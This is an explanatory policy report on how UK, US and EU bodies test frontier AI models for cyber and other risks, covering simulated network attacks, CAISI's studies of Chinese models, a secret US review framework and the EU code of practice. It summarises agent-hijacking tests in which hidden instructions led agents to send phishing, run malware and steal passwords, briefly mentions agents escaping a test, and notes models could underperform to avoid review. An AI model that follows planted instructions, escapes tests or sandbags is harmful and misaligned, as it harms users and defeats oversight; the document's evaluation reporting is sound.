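UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The interval for that result, 31% to 83%, overlaps with the first version's interval, so the difference could be due to chance. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of improvement. It focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version never completed it, but the newer one did in three of ten attempts. Both versions had the same name, and officials who relied on the April results would have underestimated the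 newer one.

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have deliberately included a route through it. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems by itself, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it plans to build simulations with active monitoring and incident response. However, the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

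### Who used the findings

UK AISI ended its evaluation by advising organisations in general to install security updates, control who has access to their systems, configure those systems securely and keep thorough logs. It also referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. This would have been good advice before Mythos Preview, but the test gave organisations a reason to follow it sooner. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, also drew on the institute's tests of the model in an open letter to business leaders in April 2026.

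The clearest early sign of official interest in the United States was that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cited. Less than two months earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. The NSA's use of the model is not evidence that officials acted on an evaluation, because an intelligence agency might want a good hacking model whatever the test results were.

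On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets the NSA decide which models are capable enough for a voluntary government review before release. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the order as the latest shift by an administration struggling to settle on a policy. The order came eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, so the model may well have influenced it, but the dates alone don't prove it.

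The White House may also have had a direct route to CAISI's findings. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. The October report dated the request to six months earlier, which would be around the time of the Mythos announcement. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the same two men about the reported halt to CAISI's publications.

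Limiting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of only a few months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. By late July, four publicly released models with closed weights had completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The evaluators had switched off safeguards that are present in the public versions of such models, so ordinary users could not necessarily repeat the attack.

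### Testing Chinese models

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. CAISI had published four more reports on Chinese models by July 2026.

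| Chinese model | Published | American models compared | Main finding on capability | Political content tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Yes |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones | Yes, in four languages |
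| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the frontier | No |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | No |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Leading American cyber models | Reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models | No |

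The 2025 report also found serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

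CAISI didn't need to negotiate for access, time or a suitable version when a model's weights were open. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, using the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. Z.ai could not narrow the test by withholding anything, but it also could not warn CAISI about mistakes, as developers sometimes do in voluntary tests.

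CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the safeguards of American models that had their filters switched on with those of Chinese models that had only the refusals they had learned in training. The comparison is fair for a business that would run the Chinese model on its own computers, because the business would get no extra filters. It may be unfair to Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test and which might behave differently.

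### Eight months or two

DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how far V4 Pro was behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were around two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI estimated the gap with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tasks together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

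p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted ability into points, on a scale where each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, including cyber and mathematics. Different weights would have produced a different gap, but CAISI's use of private tests is a good reason to trust its figure more than DeepSeek's.

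A model that is months behind the American frontier can still be dangerous if it can get through a bank's defences. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite public reports that the attackers used a Chinese AI hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### How policy chose the questions

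The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to check Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party talking points and to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The first DeepSeek report closely followed these instructions and the tasks that the Commerce Department had set in June. It covered performance, cost, security, downloads and how often the models repeated misleading Party narratives. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones.

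A sceptic could object that the White House chose the conclusion as well as what to test. When Lutnick announced the results, he said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had compared one Chinese company's models with those of two American companies, so its results could not support a claim about foreign AI in general. NIST also reported no test of whether models repeat misleading claims that suit the US government.

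CAISI can reply that it did not choose its tests to get a particular answer. In its report on V4 Pro, it wrote that it had committed to the benchmarks in advance and had not selected any based on results. It also asked American models the political questions in the 2025 report. And it published findings that were inconvenient for Washington, including that Kimi K2 Thinking beat both GPT-5 and Opus 4 on one mathematics test and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2.

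The cost results also reversed. In 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, based on a comparison with one American model that was 35% cheaper on average at similar performance. In 2026, CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI probably would not have published the second result if it had been under orders to make Chinese models look bad.

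Committing to benchmarks in advance is a good defence of CAISI's measurements, but it does not address the complaint about scope. CAISI may have tested the models honestly on subjects that the White House had chosen for political reasons. Those subjects can still be worth testing, because a company that uses a Chinese model to answer customers' questions has reason to care whether the model repeats propaganda. The results depended heavily on language. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem.

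CAISI's 2026 reports no longer covered political content. In his August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). The White House's priorities may have changed, or CAISI's small staff may have been concentrating on cyber risk. The joint test of Kimi K3, for instance, covered only cyber capabilities and took no more than a week. Readers can no longer use CAISI's reports to tell whether newer Chinese models have become more or less censored.

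### From evaluation to exclusion

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that companies were adopting the models for their low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

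The chairmen cited a NIST finding that a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) was the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. They also wrote that an American developer had reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. They concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity.

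The comparison with Mythos Preview is alarming, but it came from a competitor of Zhipu with an interest in the outcome. In CAISI's July figures, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's code engine into working attacks. A newer model could have closed that gap by September, and government testers should check claims like this.

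The committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and forbidding the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies' systems.

A ban based on a model's country of origin makes most testing unnecessary, because a Chinese model would be banned whatever its score. The committees argue for a ban because Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. If so, even a model that passed every test could be unsafe. But any model can have hidden faults, and a ban on Chinese models would do nothing about an American model that is easy to hijack. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would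 serve American interests.

The federal government can use test results when it buys AI, without imposing a general ban. In March 2026, CAISI made an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to bring its evaluation work into how the government buys AI. A purchasing agency can refuse a product or ask the supplier to fix it, which is more than UK AISI can do when it finds a weakness. Such an agency also needs somewhat different tests. For an office that wants an agent to handle its email, the hijacking results matter more than the model's score in competition mathematics, and the test has to use the same filters and settings as the product the office would buy.

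### What made results usable

Test results helped most when the testers could publish them before a model spread. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. It gave readers a few days' warning that a model able to complete The Last Ones, though only once in ten attempts, would soon be available to download. Neither government could stop the release, but organisations with weak defences could hurry to improve them.

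The institutes could work that quickly partly because they already had the simulation and the scores of earlier models. Knowing that Kimi K3 reached step 17 is more useful to officials when they can compare it with the 11 steps of GLM-5.2 or the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been public since February. Comparison with the leading American models also made the result less frightening. On the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while those models did so on 20 tasks on average.

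Testing a model quickly or comparing it with others doesn't settle what a government should do. Anthropic had made the main decision about Mythos Preview before UK AISI published anything. CAISI carefully estimated the gap between Chinese and American models, but nobody had decided what size of gap would call for a restriction, a subsidy or no action. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, sees the problem as more psychological than technical. She argues that Americans judge how large a lead they need less by benchmarks than by how threatening China's supposed advantages seem. Evaluations consistently showed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up. When she asked how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

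## The US order on covered frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told federal agencies to set a threshold for cyber capability. CAISI had published its evaluations without one. A model above the threshold is a covered frontier model, and its developer may voluntarily let the government examine it early. The threshold is secret, and the White House has declined to publish the framework that explains how the review works. A non-profit organisation has sued to obtain the framework.

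### From Mythos Preview to the signed order

About three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) met once with technology companies and once with trade groups about the security of advanced models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments.

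In May, Trump abandoned a version of the order that set the review period at 90 days. Technology leaders had already assembled at the White House for a signing ceremony, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. The order he signed in June allows up to 30 days for review. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that he signed it without a ceremony.

The shorter period limits what evaluators can do. Based on UK AISI's estimates, a human uplift study would be hard to complete in 30 days but feasible in 90. But a three-month wait would have been expensive for companies that compete to release first.

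### Section 3, clause by clause

The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 assigned the review to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA and gave them 60 days, until 1 August. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Secretary.

Clause (a) directs the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model counts as covered. They are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can withhold them. The public therefore doesn't know whether one success in ten attempts crosses the threshold, or how many tokens a model may use in each attempt. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework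 for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which has public criteria for classifying AI by risk.

The clause then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. Readers disagree about what the director is to determine. The preceding sentence in the clause is about the threshold, so the most natural reading is that the director sets it. Cooley reads the clause as letting the director decide which models exceed the threshold. Senator Ted Budd's June letter reads it as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers (Budd). The director may do all three, but the wording would matter if the NSA and another agency disagreed about a particular model.

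Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get such help.

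Under clause (c), none of this can be read as authorising a mandatory licence, permit or clearance to develop or release a model. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argued that the president had little choice, because existing national security laws give no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit models. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, he called a voluntary review the "legal ceiling" on what the executive can do without Congress.

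Section 3 also does not specify any result that should delay a release. A covered model qualifies for government access and a controlled first distribution, but its developer could finish the review, reject the NSA's concerns and release the model anyway.

### When the 30 days run

The order allows access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners". Many reports, including Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, describe this as 30 days before release, which most readers will take to mean public release.

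Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. Under the order's wording, the government could have the model from 1 September, 30 days before the banks and hospitals. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government's access would begin on 2 October, a day after the banks and hospitals got the model.

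The order does not specify how long access is limited to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days after the government first receives a model. The wording is also consistent with the White House's request in September that US agencies test new models before UK AISI did, since a foreign institute could at best be one of the "other" partners.

### How voluntary the review is

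When Trump signed the order, the White House wrote on social media that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA evidently hoped for a wider review than the White House had described.

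Developers also can't opt out of the NSA's judgement about whether a model is covered. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as warning that "Being labeled a ‘covered frontier model’ isn’t voluntary at all." A company can refuse to hand over its model, but it cannot see or contest the classified benchmark. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

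Koopman is right about the label, though the NSA needs access to a model to test it. If a developer refuses, the agency may have to wait until the model is on sale, which is too late for early access. The label would hurt the developer mainly if the government attached a further requirement to it, such as a condition for winning federal contracts. The administration had not publicly confirmed any such condition by 12 August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

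The government had already shown that it could pressure a developer in other ways. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the directive that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the bureau had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

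Hogue-Spears may still be right that no law lets the government demand a model for testing. But the government could stop Anthropic from distributing one, at least for a few weeks, and any developer thinking of refusing a voluntary review has reason to take that into account.

### Why CAISI is missing

According to Gizmodo, CAISI was the federal government's main AI testing unit in June. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it mentions NIST, which CAISI is part of, only as the route for consulting the Commerce Secretary.

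The omission followed a dispute between agencies, though the White House has not explained it. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. It concludes that the administration seemed to prefer the intelligence agencies. The NSA has a good claim to the cyber work because it knows how foreign hackers operate. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the choice, since CAISI's May 2026 agreements already allowed classified testing.

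The order changes the relationship between CAISI and the NSA. CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, to which the NSA contributes specialists, but under the order the NSA makes the decision on cyber capability, with advice from Commerce. The order covers only cyber capability and does not cancel CAISI's agreements with developers, so CAISI can continue to test for biological and chemical risks. A company whose model raises both cyber concerns and biological or chemical ones may have to deal with two agencies.

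CAISI might have more influence than the order's text suggests. The agencies must consult NIST's director, who became CAISI's acting head in July. They must also consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, both of whom Lutnick had reportedly asked to help manage CAISI. But this influence depends on who holds which job. In August, after the deadline for the framework had passed, Campus Technology reported that the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

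### What companies saw in August

ONCD sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that the White House agreed to one of their requests, which was to let them keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a product) without government interference while a model was in development.

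The request is understandable, since developers constantly compare small changes and could not stop for a review each time. But companies often run A/B tests on real users, so unless the framework limits such tests, a developer could give some of the public a version of a covered model before the government had examined it.

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had met its deadline. An official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented. The next day, White House staff went through the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also names Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details.

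Most of what the public knows about the order's text comes from people who described these meetings to Axios. They said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The classified benchmark may provide a more exact test for cyber capability, but a company without access to it would have to rely on these phrases alone.

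The framework excludes open models and explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release. This is convenient for the government, which has little hope of persuading Chinese developers to submit their models. But early testing would matter most for open models, because nobody can recall published weights. Testing them is less urgent for now because CAISI found that American models are ahead of Chinese open ones. It would become more urgent if an American or Chinese developer released an open model with the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview.

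Officials from several offices would take part in the review. Only certain employees would be allowed to use a model during that time, and the government would keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had access. These precautions address developers' reasonable fear that a government copy of an unreleased model could leak.

Companies were also told that they should share models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. The test results would then apply to the released model, but the developer would have less time to fix any problems before release. Neither the order nor the accounts of the framework mention a version with reduced safeguards, like those CAISI often received. Without one, refusals could lead the NSA to underestimate a model's cyber capability.

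The AI Now Institute complained in its article that, judging from the leaks, the framework did not address many of the core concerns about AI safety. This is a fair description of the order, which is about cyber capability and has no clause on biological weapons or loss of human control. A separate White House accord covers companies' own controls, and its signatories met officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

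### A model's path through the review

The order, the leaks and the government's descriptions of some withheld records show most of the steps a model goes through between its developer and the public.

| Stage | What happens | What the public does not know |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | The developer asks whether its model is covered | How early a company should ask, and whether refusing has consequences |
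| Benchmark | The NSA's process measures cyber capability | The tasks, the threshold, the number of attempts and the version tested |
| Government access | Officials can examine a covered model for up to 30 days | Who settles disagreements, and what follows a worrying result |
| Trusted partners | The developer submits customer lists, and the government clears organisations for early access | The criteria, the names, and whether foreign governments qualify |
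| Public release | The developer decides | How long partners have the model first |

The row on trusted partners relies on Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises a government index of documents. The index lists 28 records, nearly all emails, in which the government told AI developers which partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it withheld them because it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists sent to ONCD.

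The joint choice of partners thus seems to begin with the developer's own customers. This is a quick way to find organisations that can use the model, but it could miss the rural hospitals and small banks that the order mentions, few of which are likely to be important customers of an AI developer. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". A software company with early access can find flaws in its existing products, and perhaps build new ones, before its competitors have the model.

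Officials were choosing trusted partners before they had finished writing the rules for choosing them. The earliest of the emails is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was ready. Also in June, after the Commerce Department's directive, Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI agreed late that month to limit its newest models to partners that the government had vetted.

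No agency has published a list of the models it has reviewed. The clearest later case is Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Google announced the model on 30 September, it said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google released Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Early testers had used it to find a flaw, missed by other advanced models, that exposed sensitive personal information in hospital software. This was the kind of early use the order was meant to encourage. However, Google's account doesn't establish whether the NSA had designated Argon as a covered model, or whether officials had found anything that changed its release.

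The emails run until 17 September, so some may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which US organisations received on 1 September. They show that the government was helping to decide who would receive new models, but they don't indicate what it had learned from testing those models.

### The dispute over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers had expected to see the framework's details. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that the details being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Three sources said the details would go only to companies involved in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

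The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). This is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and avoid a review. A foreign government could also learn which attacks the NSA worries about most.

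There is also a case for withholding the names of trusted partners. Criminals could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to decide where to try to steal it. But it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which office signs off on a review, what a company must do to take part, or how it can appeal if the government rejects one of its customers. The White House could publish this information and keep the tasks, scores and names secret.

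Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the largest developers. They have read the rules and can plan their releases around them, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a further advantage because they could ask for changes before the framework was final.

The effect on small companies may be limited at first, because Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The disadvantage would grow as a company approached the frontier, because the company and its investors would have to guess whether its next model was covered and whether to allow an extra month before release. A small developer could ask the government, but it would be negotiating over rules that its larger competitors already knew.

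In September, a coalition of groups on the left and right called on the White House to publish the framework, Stan reported. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence about high-stakes AI in place of "institutional faith". NNSA's nuclear tests drew the same complaint, though Anthropic did publish some results for the classifier.

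### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents. On 1 September it sued all four: ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It did not sue the NSA, which makes the central decision under the order.

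The group asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the criteria for access and the legal basis. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. It also asked for records on GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which the White House had announced in July.

Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies excluded from early access cannot find out why. Secrecy also makes it harder to detect favouritism. The group was particularly worried about this because the administration had "retaliated against AI companies" before, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, independent evaluators could not tell whether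 the government's review checked for that kind of failure.

Protect Democracy asked for a quick decision because each new model might go through the review before the public learned the rules. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) added that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. The group proposed that the agencies finish their searches by 15 September and release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

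The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, reports that ONCD said in a letter dated 30 October that the government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding all of them in full. They included a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

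The government claimed that the framework was exempt from disclosure on three grounds, including national security. That exemption protects only properly classified information, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August and with the meeting where White House staff took companies through the text. The government may have classified the document later, or only some passages may be classified. But in its letter, the government also claimed that no part of any record could reasonably be separated and released.

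The other two grounds were a 2015 cybersecurity law and an exemption that protects internal government deliberations, presidential communications and lawyers' advice. Its protection for deliberations is easier to understand for a draft than for a finished framework that agencies are applying to companies.

It better fits another withheld record, a 24 May draft of the executive order with a discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government identified this draft as the record that covers the legal basis for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. A truly voluntary test may need little legal authority, but the public has more reason to ask for a legal basis when officials clear some organisations to receive a commercial product and leave others waiting.

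A judge can inspect withheld records in private and order the government to release any part that no exemption covers. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims, and the framework was still unpublished.

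## The European Union: a scope written into a code and backed by law

The European Union legally requires companies that offer the most capable models to evaluate them, whereas in Britain and the United States a developer can decline to have its model tested before release. A code of practice sets out which risks the companies must cover. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026.

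### The duty and the code

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The definition of systemic risk reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely as other companies build on a model.

Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models and their hardware from cyber-attacks. A developer can't avoid these duties by publishing a model's weights, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

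The article doesn't specify any risk, threshold or length of test. Much of that detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that signs the code can use its adherence to the code to show that it obeys the law, although this isn't conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

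### Who wrote it and who signed it

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months, according to a statement the experts published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the group on technical protections, and the former MEP Marietje Schaake the group on governance. Developers, civil society groups and others could comment on the drafts. Governments took part at the end, when the Commission and the AI Board, where member states sit, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

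The text became shorter over these rounds. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten. The third draft also left out key performance indicators, which would have measured how well companies kept their commitments, and said that readers should not expect any in the final version. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

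The code appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies will test for dangerous capabilities, because the safety chapter applies only to the few that provide the most advanced models.

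### From a list of risks to a release decision

A signatory first writes a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before it places a model on the EU market, it must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and repeat the process.

Every signatory has to assess four risks:

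| Risk | What the code means by it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | The model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

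The first three resemble the subjects that UK AISI and CAISI test. The fourth is closer to the persuasion and disinformation on the 2023 British list, which ministers no longer mention.

The developer must also look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to mental health, concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare. The developer must consider past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel, but it makes the first judgement about which of these risks its model poses.

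For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, which serve as a threat model. It then evaluates the model, trying at least as hard to draw out its abilities as the attackers in those scenarios would. The testers should get the version with the fewest protections, enough computing power and adequate time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. UK AISI has asked developers for similar conditions, but it can't require them.

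The developer also sets its own thresholds, which the code calls systemic risk tiers. These must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks in the table. It must explain how its tiers keep the risks acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in testing or protections that fail. The code does not specify where to set the tiers or how large to make the margin, so two companies could get the same test result and reach different conclusions.

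Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on a particular risk. To use it, a developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, find no meaningful increase in the model's benchmark scores, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The second applies when the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days.

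The evaluators must not be financially dependent on the developer or controlled by it, and the developer may not store or analyse their tests without permission. But the developer chooses the evaluators, and the code does not specify whether one that earns much of its income from a single company still counts as independent.

### One invented model

Suppose a signatory wants to release a model called B. The AI Office already has a report on its predecessor, A, whose risks the developer found acceptable, so A can serve as the reference. The developer compares the two:

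| Risk | B compared with A | External evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Same scores and no relevant differences | Not required |
| Harmful manipulation | Slightly lower scores and no relevant differences | Not required |
| Cyber offence | Much higher scores | Required |
| Loss of control | Same scores, but B can work for days without supervision | Required |
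| Damage to teenagers' mental health | A new risk, because B will power a companion app | Required |

The developer added the last risk itself. If it searches for someone qualified to test for that risk and finds nobody, it can go ahead without an external evaluation, but it must treat the missing test as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

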